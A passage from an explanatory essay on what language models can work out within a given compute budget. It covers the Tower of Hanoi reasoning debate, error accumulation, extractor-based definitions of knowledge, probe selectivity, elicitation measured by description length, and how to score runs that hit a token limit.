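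However, a model can still derive a good deal without thinking tokens. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of relatively easy competition maths problems without thinking, and 51% when given meaningless filler before answering.

How much a model can work out between one written token and the next also depends on its design. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* discusses one measure of this, the longest chain of computation that never passes through something people can read, such as written thinking. In a standard model, the number of layers keeps the chain short. A model that looped its internal state many times before writing anything would have a longer chain, so "within 1,000 tokens" could allow much more computation in one model than in another.

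For the models tested so far, the gap between what they can answer with and without thinking has been growing. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how long a task can be, in human working time, for a model to have a 50% chance of completing it without thinking. This length has been doubling about half as fast as in an earlier study of software tasks where models could think, which found a doubling time of 182 days. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and some of those in the no-thinking tests require only recall. But the two trends separated after GPT-4, and Redwood attributes this to most of the gains since then having come from reasoning that models write out. If so, a growing share of the answers that models can reach are ones they know only with a large compute budget.

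## Does knowing the method count as knowing the solution?

Some answers take a lot of compute mainly because they are long. A child can learn the method for the Tower of Hanoi in an afternoon, but solving a tall stack takes many thousands of moves. In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that leading models failed at this puzzle with surprisingly few disks. Critics replied that the models knew the solution and only lacked the space to write it out.

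### Collapse at eight disks

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave four kinds of puzzle to models that think before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. They also tested Claude with thinking off and DeepSeek-V3, the non-thinking counterpart of R1. For the Tower of Hanoi, the prompt stated the rules, showed a solution for three disks and asked for the complete list of moves. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, and each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A simulator played through every list, and a single illegal move made the attempt a failure. The list did not have to be the shortest possible.

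Claude with thinking almost always solved the puzzle with 5 disks. The thinking models began to collapse at 7 or 8 disks, later than models without thinking, and a little beyond that they never succeeded. R1, for example, solved 18.2% of puzzles with 8 disks and practically none with 9.

As the puzzles grew, the models at first used more thinking tokens. Near the size where they started to fail, they began to use fewer, although most were far below their token limit. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude.

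Shojaee and colleagues then added pseudocode for the standard recursive solution to the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out. Following a method should take much less work than finding one, but the models' accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before. The researchers concluded that models have trouble executing logical steps as well as devising them.

They found the same with a second puzzle, Checker Jumping, but that result is weaker evidence about execution. The pseudocode tries each possible move and backs up when it gets stuck, so a model that follows it still has to search for the solution.

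### Did the models run out of room?

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the tests could not distinguish "reasoning from typing". (Lawsen credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing.) In a replication posted on Twitter, a model stopped partway through a long list of moves, writing "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They did this with "very high accuracy", using fewer than 5,000 tokens.

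Whether a list fits under the limit is a matter of arithmetic. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens a move, the list for N disks needs about 10 × (2ᴺ − 1) tokens:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

A limit of 64,000 tokens therefore has room for the list of moves for 12 disks, with some tokens left for thinking, but not for 13. No model could have written out the 15-disk list, so a failure at that size would not be evidence about its abilities. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed sizes above 12 from their results. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) leaves out any puzzle whose shortest solution would not fit within the limit.

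But the output limit can't explain a collapse at 8 disks, where the list of moves takes up only 4% of it. Lawsen first put the ceiling at 6 or 7 disks, assuming that models rewrite the whole list at every step of their thinking. Commenters pointed out that they don't, and Lawsen conceded in the revised version that the collapse comes well before the limit. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, calculate a ceiling of about 13 disks and incorrectly write that this matches the sizes where Apple's models failed.

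Lawsen now suggests that models choose to stop early because they misjudge how much room they have. This may explain some of the failures and perhaps the shorter thinking. However, a model that stops to save space should leave a list of moves that is correct up to the point where it stops. The lists Shojaee and colleagues examined contained illegal moves, typically around move 40 or 50 of the 255 needed for 8 disks and around move 100 of the 1,023 needed for 10.

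Lawsen was right about another of Apple's puzzles, River Crossing, where the test scored models as failing cases that had no solution. Actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. If the boat holds three, the puzzle can't be solved for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases, and replied that most of their models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

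The program test is harder to weigh. Lawsen gives no exact success rate and says there was no budget for enough trials. A Tower of Hanoi program is also a standard programming exercise, so the models may have recalled it whole. That would still count as knowing the method, since most people who know it learned it from a book or a teacher. But it doesn't show that the models could follow the method themselves. Shojaee and colleagues compare using programs to a student wanting to use software on an integration exam. The teacher already has the answers and wants to see whether the student can do the steps.

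With less familiar puzzles, a program can also contain a wrong method. Khan and colleagues let two OpenAI models write and run code for River Crossing with 20 pairs and a boat that holds four. GPT-4o chose a plausible but faulty plan and used its code to print an invalid solution. The other model, o4-mini, also began with a faulty plan, but tested it, found that it failed and switched to one that worked.

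### How small errors add up

A model that knows the method and has enough room to write out the answer can still fail because it has to get every move right. If each token is correct with probability p, independently of the others, a list of T tokens is correct with probability pᵀ. Lawsen notes that at 99.99% accuracy per token, a model would get through 10,000 tokens without an error less than 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it would almost never succeed. These figures assume that the model never corrects a mistake.

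Errors like these would look like a sudden collapse even if the model hit no limit on its reasoning, because each added disk doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the chance of success. R1's 18.2% success rate at 8 disks corresponds to about 99.3% accuracy per move. With that accuracy at every size, it would succeed 81% of the time at 5 disks, 43% at 7, 18% at 8, 3% at 9 and 0.1% at 10.

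Some of Apple's results don't fit a steady error rate. If the rate were steady, the first error should come at about the same place in any long list, but Claude made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks and after move 100 with 10. Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether the errors came from unlucky sampling by making R1 always choose the most probable token. It collapsed slightly earlier, at 8 disks instead of 9, so R1's most probable next token must have been wrong at some points in the list.

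In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured execution with a task that needs no planning and no stored knowledge. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one of the words and had to add its number to a running total. Most of the models got the first step right nearly every time. But when they answered without thinking, even the best of the seven, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

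To relate accuracy on one step to the length of task a model can finish, Sinha and colleagues set pᴴ equal to a chosen success rate s and solve for H:

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

For a 50% chance of success (s = 0.5), a model that is 99% accurate per step can complete about 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% accurate can complete about 693. The difference in accuracy is too small to notice on a short test, but it makes the feasible task about ten times longer.

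They also found that the error rate rose as the task went on. To find out why, they replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they had written, some deliberately wrong. The more wrong answers the history contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. Larger models handled a long history better, but wrong answers in it still reduced their accuracy. Wrong answers did not affect Qwen3 models with thinking on, perhaps because they worked out each turn afresh.

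Thinking also let models take many more steps in a single answer. Sinha and colleagues looked for the largest number of words a model could add up at once with at least 80% accuracy. Without thinking, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not manage more than six. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 steps. If it made moves in the Tower of Hanoi that reliably, it would complete an 8-disk list about 97% of the time but a 15-disk list only about 3% of the time, however many tokens it had. (The comparison is rough, partly because a model can add numbers in any order, whereas each move in the puzzle depends on the position before it.)

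### One move at a time

If the length of the answer were the main obstacle, asking for the list of moves in pieces should help. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each new prompt from the position where the last answer ended. They ran ten trials at each size from 3 to 10 disks, and Gemini still failed consistently from about 8 disks. They conclude that the output limit was only part of the problem and that the model's reasoning also contributed.

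The experiment makes each answer shorter, but the model still has to get all 255 moves right. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the token limit as the explanation, but much weaker evidence against an accumulation of small errors. A long answer also isn't always a difficult one. The same model did very well on River Crossing once Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles. With a boat for four, it reliably got as many as 100 pairs across. It had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings work.

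In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) let models play the puzzle instead of writing out a solution. A program blocked illegal moves and showed the model the new position after every move. The model no longer had to keep track of the disks, and it could always undo a legal move in the wrong direction. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, both without thinking, collapsed at smaller sizes than when they wrote the whole list of moves at once. They looped, returning to earlier positions and often repeating the same moves from there.

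These were single runs of two models, so the exact sizes mean little. But the loops are hard to explain as slips in carrying out a known method, because someone who knew how to continue from any position would recover from a wrong move. The two models often seem not to have known which move came next, although they could write long stretches of a correct list.

Su and colleagues suggest that writing the list in one go may let a model draw on solutions it has memorized. This weakens Sinha and colleagues' argument, which infers that the models Apple tested knew the correct plan from the fact that they followed it for many moves before going wrong. The first 31 moves of the 8-disk solution are the 5-disk solution, with the pegs renamed if necessary, and the next 32 complete the 6-disk solution. A model that had memorized the lists for small puzzles could therefore make dozens of correct moves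 without being able to apply the method to a larger puzzle. Apple's simulator also recorded an error only when a move was illegal, so a model could have departed from the correct plan before its first recorded error.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason before answering, to solve the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They called the model separately for each move and gave it the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model had to return the next move and the resulting position, and it could not run code.

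Short answers were wrong about once in 1,000 times, which would have ruined a million-move list almost at once. So Meyerson and colleagues asked for each move several times and accepted an answer only when it had three more votes than any other. They threw out answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because those were wrong more often. If each answer is right with probability p, and in the worst case all the wrong answers agree, the right one wins by a margin of k votes with probability

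1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p = 0.999 and a margin of k = 3, the vote picks a wrong move about once in a billion moves, so the whole list should be correct about 99.9% of the time. With a margin of two, it would be correct only about 35% of the time. The actual run had no errors, though one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

The voting explains how the model got through a million moves, but it would hardly have been necessary for 8 disks, which take only 255. A model that makes one error in 1,000 moves would solve 8 disks without voting about 77% of the time. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, consistently failed at 8 disks. Meyerson and colleagues also found that the error rate on a single move barely changed as they added disks.

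The form of the method may explain much of this difference. Meyerson and colleagues supplied a strategy that works for any even number of disks. The usual rule of this kind is to alternate between moving the smallest disk one peg in a fixed direction and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. To apply the rule, the model needs only the position and the last move. The recursive pseudocode in Apple's prompt produces the same list of moves, but a model that follows it has to keep track of which smaller stacks it has moved and which remain. A correct description of a method can therefore still be hard for a model to use. The separate calls probably also helped, because the model couldn't see its earlier answers.

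Two prompts also test moves without asking for the full list. *LEAD* (2026) gives the model a position from partway through the game and tells it that it doesn't have to solve the whole puzzle. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supplies a method for 10 disks and asks for only the first 30 moves. It also shuffles the numbers on the disks, which makes a memorized list less useful.

### The method, the moves and the list

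A correct program for 15 disks shows that a model knows the method, at least well enough to write it down. A correct move from an unfamiliar position shows that the model can apply a method, though in the million-step run the researchers had supplied that method. Only a complete list of moves shows that a model can produce one, as Claude could for 5 disks. A model can write the program and still fail the other two tests.

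Whether knowing the method counts as knowing the solution depends partly on what "solution" means. In the legend behind the Tower of Hanoi, monks are moving 64 disks. At one move a second, they will need about 585 billion years, so nobody will ever see the whole list of moves. Mathematicians would still call the puzzle solved, and they would use "the solution" to mean the method.

The method for the Tower of Hanoi also gives a person more of the answer than the school method for multiplication does. She can find any move without working through the ones before it, whereas she has to do much of a long multiplication to get the middle digits. The prompt in *A model of errors in transformers* uses a rule that finds which disk moves from the position of the last 1 in the move number's binary form. If that 1 is in the final place, the smallest disk moves. If it is one place further left, the second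 smallest moves, and so on. Move 20,000 is 100111000100000 in binary, so the sixth-smallest disk moves. With 15 disks, a similar calculation shows that it goes from the first peg to the second.

A model that could do this reliably would know any particular move within a small budget, in the sense of the previous section, but would know the whole list only within a very large one. It would be natural to say that the model knew the solution but lacked the room to write it out. Aaronson's account of known primes supports this. On his view, we know a number if we have a fast method for producing its digits, even if they would never fit on Earth.

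However, that account assumes that whoever has the method can carry it out correctly. A model that gets one move in 1,000 wrong would need more than a larger token limit to produce the 15-disk list. It would have to spend some of the extra tokens finding and correcting its mistakes.

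## Whose knowledge is it when a helper draws the answer out?

When gpt-4.1-mini solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, it relied on a strategy that Meyerson and colleagues supplied and on a vote on every move. It would be odd to say that the model knew the whole solution by itself.

Most ways of finding out what a model knows involve some help. Prompts, probes, repeated sampling and further training are all extractors, procedures that draw an answer out of a system. But an extractor can also supply the answer itself, as a leading question does, so with enough help any system, even a waterfall, will yield any answer.

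### A waterfall that plays chess

Aaronson discusses an argument that Hilary Putnam and John Searle have each made in some form. Water reaches the top of a waterfall in one of a huge number of possible states, and the laws of physics turn each one into a particular final state at the bottom. Someone could let each starting state stand for a chess position, and the final state it leads to stand for a good move in that position. The waterfall would then compute chess moves, though with different labels it would factor numbers. The conclusion is that what a computation means always depends on an outside observer, so the mind can't simply be a computation.

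Aaronson considers what it would take to play chess using Niagara Falls. The player would need a procedure that turns a position into a starting state for the waterfall and then reads a good move from the result. He thinks any such procedure would almost certainly have to solve the chess problem itself. He conjectures that for any program that plays chess by consulting the waterfall, another program plays equally well without it, using similar time and memory. Aaronson doesn't prove this, but it suggests a useful test, which is to remove the system and conclude that it contributed nothing if the helper does just as well.

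This test can mislead if the helper is too strong. Complexity theorists faced a similar difficulty in defining the hardest problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. They call a problem hardest if a helper program with access to its answers can solve all the others. If the helper could run for polynomial time, every problem would count as hardest, because the helper could solve the others without those answers. Theorists therefore use a weaker helper, such as a program whose working memory grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Aaronson concludes that calling two computations equivalent is meaningful only if the helper that translates between them couldn't do either one alone.

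Likewise, if a language model's helper can multiply twenty-digit numbers, a correct answer from the two together doesn't show whether the model knew it.

### Proofs of knowledge

Cryptographers needed an exact definition of knowledge because people often have to prove that they know a secret, such as a key, without revealing it. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff suggested the idea of a "proof of knowledge" in the 1980s. Bellare and Goldreich (1992), in *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge*, found the usual formal versions unsatisfactory and proposed a new one. Roughly, a machine knows a secret if an efficient program, called a knowledge extractor, can use the machine to output the secret.

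Suppose everyone knows that 2ˣ leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23, and Peggy claims to know x. Here x is 7, which anyone could find by trial and error, but real systems use numbers with hundreds of digits. Peggy picks a random number r from 0 to 10, say 3, and announces the remainder 2ʳ leaves, which is 8. A verifier then tosses a coin to decide whether to ask her for r or for r + x, where sums above 10 start again from 0. If she answers 3 for r, the verifier checks that 2³ leaves 8. If she answers 10 for r + x, the verifier checks that 2¹⁰ leaves the same remainder as 8 × 13, which is 12.

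Neither answer reveals x by itself. If Peggy doesn't know x, she can prepare for one of the two questions but not both, so she will pass each round half the time. She would pass twenty rounds in a row only about once in a million attempts.

Now suppose Peggy is a computer program. An extractor can run it until it announces 8, ask for r and get 3. It can then rewind the program to just after the announcement, ask for r + x and get 10. Subtracting 3 from 10 gives x, which is 7. The verifier couldn't do this, because it gets only one answer per announcement. The program knows x in the sense that a very simple procedure can extract x from it.

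Bellare and Goldreich's definition also says how long the extractor may take. Let p be the probability that the machine convinces the verifier, and let κ be the "knowledge error", which allows for success by luck and is ½ for one round of Peggy's test. Whenever p is greater than κ, the extractor must output the secret in an expected number of steps of at most

nᶜ / (p − κ),

where n is the length of the public statement and c is a constant. If one machine beats κ by twice as much as another, the extractor gets half as long. If a machine does no better than κ, the definition doesn't require the extractor to get anything out of it.

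This definition avoids the waterfall problem because a single extractor has to work for every machine that beats κ and for every secret. An extractor with one answer written into it, like a leading question or the labels on the waterfall, would fail on other secrets. The time limit also keeps the extractor from finding a well-chosen secret by searching for it. But if the secret is easy to find, as x is here, the extractor can ignore the machine and work out the secret itself, so the definition is useful only for secrets that are hard to find without help.

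### From secrets to models

Extractors can use language models much as they use Peggy's program. A tester can rewind a model to any token and continue from there as often as she likes, which she can't do with a person, who remembers earlier questions. As with Peggy's program, extraction takes longer when the success rate is lower. A tester who can check answers needs about 1,000 samples on average if the model is right once in 1,000 samples, and ten if it is right one time in ten.

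An average is less helpful when a test has a fixed budget. Goldreich, in *Strong Proofs of Knowledge*, notes that the 1992 definition depends on expected running time and proposes one that uses only strict time limits. With the model that is right once in 1,000 samples, a tester limited to 1,000 samples would get at least one right answer only 63% of the time, and would need about 3,000 samples to get one 95% of the time.

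The definition also doesn't distinguish recall from derivation, because it counts each use of the machine as one step, however much work the machine does inside. A machine that recomputes the secret every time therefore counts as knowing it just as well as one that has stored it. If a single use of a model allows 10,000 tokens of thinking, the model could count as knowing a twenty-digit product it had never worked out before. Halevi and Micali (1998), in *More on Proofs of Knowledge*, point out that earlier definitions specify little about the machine that gives the proof. Their stricter definition requires the machine's time on the proof to be comparable to its time in an extraction. This suggests reporting how much work a model did each time the extractor used it.

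The definition is harder to apply to simple facts. A program can check a factorization or a formal proof, but no calculation will show whether Elizabeth died in 1603. The extractor also can only query the machine, without access to its internals. Prompting and sampling work this way, but probing reads the model's internals and fine-tuning changes them.

For any single question, some short program prints the right answer. Aaronson deals with a related problem by asking which families of questions someone can answer quickly, rather than whether she knows one answer. But a question can belong to several families, as he admits. "Is 432,150 composite?" is hard if it represents questions about all large numbers and easy if it represents questions about numbers that end in 0. So a tester who says a model knows how to answer a question has to say which other questions she expects it to answer the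 same way.

### How much did the search contribute?

Suppose a safe has a million possible combinations, and anyone can try as many as they like. A model that has read a lot about the owner suggests the right combination once in every 1,000 samples. A program tries each suggestion until the safe opens.

Picking one combination out of a million equally likely ones takes log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits of information. If N is the number of combinations and p is the model's chance of suggesting the right one, the model supplies log₂(pN) bits and the search supplies the other log₂(1/p). Here each of them supplies about 10. The shares for other success rates are:

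| Correct suggestions | Average tries | Bits from the model | Bits from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 17 | 3 |
| All | 1 | 20 | 0 |

The first row is the waterfall case. The safe would open eventually, but random guesses would open it just as fast. In the second row, the model supplies only half of the bits, but this cuts the number of tries the program needs from a million to 1,000. The model knew something about the combination without knowing the combination itself.

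The search depends on trying combinations on the safe to find the right one. Suppose instead that one wrong try locks the safe forever. The program then has to choose among the model's suggestions before trying any of them. If the wrong suggestions are spread evenly over the other combinations, it can count how often each suggestion appears and try the most frequent. In 10,000 samples, the right combination will appear about ten times, and no other is likely to appear more than twice. All 20 bits then come from the model, because counting adds no information about the safe, but collecting them takes ten times as many samples.

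Models' wrong answers are usually less scattered than this. If the model wrongly suggests its owner's birthday once in every 100 samples, the birthday will almost certainly have the highest count, and more samples will make that even more likely. The same would happen with the Volvo B58, where each sample had a 76% chance of giving the wrong answer, BMW.

### Measuring a probe's share

For the safe, we know how well a random guesser would do. A probe is harder to assess because it learns from examples, so the researcher needs some way to distinguish what the model already had from what the probe learned.

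In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed "control tasks" to help test whether a probe's answers come from the model or from the probe itself. Suppose a probe learns to read the part of speech of each word from a model's internal states, and gets 97% right. The states may represent parts of speech, or they may only identify the word, and the probe has memorized that "dog" is a noun. The researcher gives every word a random label, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb, and trains the same kind of probe on those labels. The model can't have learned the random labels, so the new probe's accuracy shows how much a probe of that kind can memorize.

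Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity. If the probe gets 97% on the real task and 92% on the random labels, its selectivity is only 5 points, and we can learn little about the model from the 97%. If it gets 70% on the random labels, its selectivity is 27 points. They found that the probes researchers commonly used on ELMo, a language model from 2018, were not selective.

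A control task would also show that the waterfall doesn't know chess, because anyone who can label each final state with a good move can label it with a random move just as easily. But a control task tests whether a helper has memorized answers, and a helper can also compute them. A probe that reads two numbers from a model's internal states and multiplies them would give the right product for numbers it had never seen. It would fail completely on random answers to new pairs because they follow no pattern. Its selectivity would therefore be nearly perfect, even though the probe did all the multiplication.

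A 2020 paper by Yilun Xu and colleagues gives a measure that takes the helper's computing power into account. The researcher first chooses a set V of predictors that the helper may use, such as all simple probes of a certain kind. Let X be what the helper sees and Y the answer. Then

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average value of −log₂ f(Y | X) for any predictor f in V,

where f(Y | X) is the probability that f gives to the right answer after it sees X. This is the number of bits the best allowed predictor still lacks. Let H_V(Y) be the same quantity when the predictor sees nothing. The usable information in X about Y is

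I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If a predictor gives each of four options a probability of ¼, it lacks 2 bits of information about the answer. If reading X lets it give the right option a probability of ½ every time, it lacks only 1 bit, so X contained 1 bit of usable information.

In ordinary information theory, as in Hintikka's logic, multiplying two numbers adds no information, because the numbers already determine their product. But for a predictor that can do only a few steps of arithmetic, two twenty-digit numbers contain little usable information about their product. Once a model has written out the multiplication, the same predictor can copy the product from the last line. Computation can therefore increase usable information, which makes usable information a better description of what a model gains by thinking.

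To estimate the model's share, we can subtract what the helper could do with the question alone:

I_V(question and model's output → answer) − I_V(question → answer).

For a chess position and a waterfall, this should be close to zero. The result still depends on the predictor, V. A predictor that can multiply gains no information from a model's correct product, and a very weak one might not be able to read what the model wrote. Like Aaronson's helpers, V needs to be too weak to solve the problem alone.

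### Elicitation or teaching?

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of a task, is a much more powerful kind of help because it can give a model abilities it never had. Researchers distinguish eliciting an ability the model already has from teaching it a new one. The two can look the same from outside, because in both cases the model fails before the training and succeeds after it.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, try to measure how much a model takes from its training examples. Before the model trains on each example, they record −log₂ of the probability it gives to the right answer, which is how many bits it would need to encode that answer. They then subtract the average number of bits the model needs for a new example once training is over. The sum of the differences is the excess description length, or EDL:

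EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L),

where ℓᵢ is the number of bits for example i before the model trains on it, and L is the fully trained model's average on new examples.

Suppose two models start out guessing on yes-or-no questions, so each answer takes 1 bit to encode. After 100 training examples, both need only 0.1 bits for a new question. The first model reached that level after one example, so the other 99 add nothing and its EDL is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 bits. The second improved steadily and needed 0.55 bits per example on average, so its EDL is 100 × (0.55 − 0.1) = 45 bits. Both models ended up equally good, but the second learned 50 times as much from the training. The first probably needed to learn only what the task was.

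Donoway and colleagues use simple mathematical models to explain such differences. If a model can already apply 1,024 rules, an example that fits only one of them removes 10 bits of uncertainty about which rule to use. But if a task has 100 separate parts and the model must see an example of each, it will need about 519 random examples on average. When the training answers are random, EDL should be about zero, so researchers can use random answers as a check, much like a control task. Models also learn the format of an answer quickly, which can look like an early gain in ability, so Donoway and colleagues recommend measuring only the tokens that contain the answer.

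*Bits That Count* (2026) applies EDL to arithmetic, reading, science questions and several other tasks. It reports that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform comparably well. In many cases, a few bits from a single example brought out a large part of a model's best performance. This matters for safety because a dangerous ability that one example can unlock is a greater risk than one that needs extensive training.

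Limiting how many parameters training can change also limits how much it can teach the model. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the gap between an untuned model and a fully fine-tuned one. If each parameter takes 16 bits, 100 of them hold at most 1,600 bits. An answer key for 1,000 four-option questions, with all options equally likely, would take 2,000 bits, so it would not fit in those parameters. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. Ten thousand could hold 160,000 bits, so training them could teach the model much more.

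Another way to separate the help's contribution from the model's is to give the same help to different models. In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, training on 29 examples of reasoning by DeepSeek R1 brought out substantial reasoning ability in a version of Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. The versions with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters improved slightly or got worse. The 29 examples therefore can't have contained the whole ability. But larger models may learn new things faster, so this doesn't prove that the largest model could already reason this way.

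A small amount of training is generally good evidence of elicitation only when what the model gains is large. It takes about 10 bits to pick out one year from a thousand, so one sentence about Elizabeth I can teach a model when she died. Specifying the product of two twenty-digit numbers takes at most about 133 bits. A low EDL can suggest that a model already knew how to multiply, because that skill would show up in many new problems, but it can't show that the model already knew one particular product. To test for stored facts, researchers have to keep the tested facts out of the training, as Yang, Zang and colleagues did when they trained models to answer without thinking.

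### A second model reads the reasoning

In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (October 2026), Wang, Xue and colleagues used another model as the helper. They ran seven thinking models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-OSS 120B, on five sets of multiple-choice questions, then cut off each model's saved thinking at various points. In one condition, the model had to answer immediately from its unfinished thinking. In another, Jev, a "decision model" from TypeSafe AI, read the question, the options and roughly the last 1,000 tokens of the thinking, then chose an option. Jev writes no text and scores the options in a single forward pass.

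With a limit of 1,500 tokens, Jev's choices were right 75.8% of the time, compared with 71.7% for the models' forced answers. With no limit, the models scored 76.9%. More than half of the runs finished within the 1,500-token limit. Wang and colleagues kept the model's own answer for those runs and included them in both 1,500-token figures. On the truncated runs alone, Jev led by 8.6 points. It also led by about 8 points when the models got the same 1,000 tokens to read, so the amount of text doesn't explain the difference.

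Jev's correct answers don't establish that the models had reached the right answers in their thinking but couldn't state them, because Jev could answer many of the questions without reading that thinking. It scored 68.0% when it saw only the questions and options, while the seven models scored 53.4% when they had to answer without thinking. Some of that 14.6-point lead may come from earlier exposure to the questions, which are public, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

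Jev's lead also tended to be small where it did badly alone. On MedXpertQA, a set of hard medical questions, it scored 32.2% without any reasoning, and at 1,500 tokens it beat the forced answers by 2.4 points. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 78.3% alone and then led by 9.2 points. (MedQA, an easier medical test, doesn't fit the pattern. Jev scored 88.6% alone but led by only 0.9 points, probably because most runs finished within the limit and the models' forced answers were already very accurate.)

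Wang and colleagues tried a second reader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, in two versions, one that chose an option directly and one that wrote a short answer. With only the questions, they scored 54.2% and 55.2%, close to the seven models' 53.4%. At 1,500 tokens, they scored 72.9% and 72.5%, only about a point above the forced answers. So a reader that started at about the models' level got little more out of their thinking than they did.

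The reasoning did contain useful information. Wang and colleagues compared each reader's answer from the question alone with its answer after reading some of the reasoning. When Jev read the first tenth, 6.2% of its answers changed from wrong to right, but 3.7% changed from right to wrong. When it read the end of the full reasoning, these figures were 14.4% and 5.2%. On GPQA-Diamond, the first tenth didn't help Jev, but the end of the reasoning raised its score by 10.9 points. A run that stopped early on those questions had probably not yet produced much that Jev could use.

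The questions that Jev and both versions of Luna got wrong by themselves give a better idea of what the reasoning contributed. After reading the end of the full reasoning, the three got 34.2%, 34.0% and 33.7% of these right, so Jev's advantage almost disappeared. On questions that all three had first answered correctly, Jev was the least likely to change to a wrong answer after reading the first tenth of the reasoning. A large part of its lead on unfinished reasoning may therefore come from already knowing the answer and keeping it after reading the reasoning.

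Jev's lead also varied with how researchers forced an answer. For five of the models, they sent the unfinished thinking back with a request for an immediate answer, and Jev led by 2.9 points overall. For the other two, they closed the thinking and made the model continue with an option letter, and Jev led by 7.2 points. The two groups contained different models, so the method may not have caused the larger gap, but some of these models may have been able to give more right answers if asked another way.

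Jev's 75.8% is therefore a joint score for two models, and the first model shouldn't get credit for all of it. When a teacher finishes a student's incomplete sum, the result doesn't show how much the student knew. Luna gives a fairer estimate of the first model's knowledge because it started with little advantage. On the truncated runs, Luna beat the forced answers by about 2 points, and some of that gain may have come from things Luna knew and the first model didn't.

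## How should a capability test treat a run that hits its limit?

Wang and colleagues used a second model to read their unfinished runs, but most testers have only a list of results to turn into a score. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and 10 incorrectly, and reaches its token limit on the other 20 without answering.

### One set of results, several scores

If the tester counts the 20 truncated runs as wrong, the score is 70%. If she leaves them out, the model got 70 of 80 questions right, or 87.5%. Both figures come from the same formula,

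score = (70 + 20q) / 100,

where q is the share of the 20 questions that the model would have got right with enough room. Counting the runs as wrong sets q to 0. Leaving them out sets q to 0.875, which assumes that the model would do as well on the questions it didn't finish as on the ones it did. A tester who knows nothing about q can say only that the score with enough room would be between 70% and 90%.

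She can narrow this range by rerunning the 20 questions with a larger limit. Suppose 15 now finish, nine with the right answer and six with a wrong one. The model then has 79 right answers, 16 wrong ones and five truncated runs, so the range is 79% to 84%. The earlier figure of 87.5% is above this range because the model got only 60% of the newly finished questions right.

She can also stop the model's thinking and make it answer at once. If each question has four options and the unfinished thinking doesn't help, the model will guess about five of the 20 correctly and score about 75%.

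| Treatment of the 20 runs | Score | What the score describes |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 70% | Success within the limit |
| Leave out | 87.5% | Success on the questions the model finished |
| Force an answer | about 75%, if the model guesses | Success with interrupted thinking |
| Report bounds | 70–90% | Every score that the results allow |
| Rerun with more | 79–84% | Every score that the new results allow |

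The bounds do not include sampling error. With 100 questions, a score of 70% has a standard error of about 4.6 points, because another 100 questions of the same kind might be easier or harder. Adding questions would reduce this error, but if a fifth of the runs still hit the limit, the range between the bounds would stay 20 points wide.

Now suppose a second model finishes all 100 questions and gets 76 right. It beats the first model by 76% to 70% at the original limit but loses at the larger limit, where the first model gets at least 79%. A customer who can afford only the original limit should choose the second model, while a researcher who wants to know which model can solve more problems should rank the first higher.

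### Reaching the limit without leaving a blank

Verma ran Qwen3-8B on the school maths problems at seven token limits in all, with everything else fixed:

| Token limit | Problems right (%) | Runs that hit the limit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08 | 100.0 |
| 16 | 1.36 | 100.0 |
| 64 | 2.27 | 100.0 |
| 128 | 4.85 | 99.1 |
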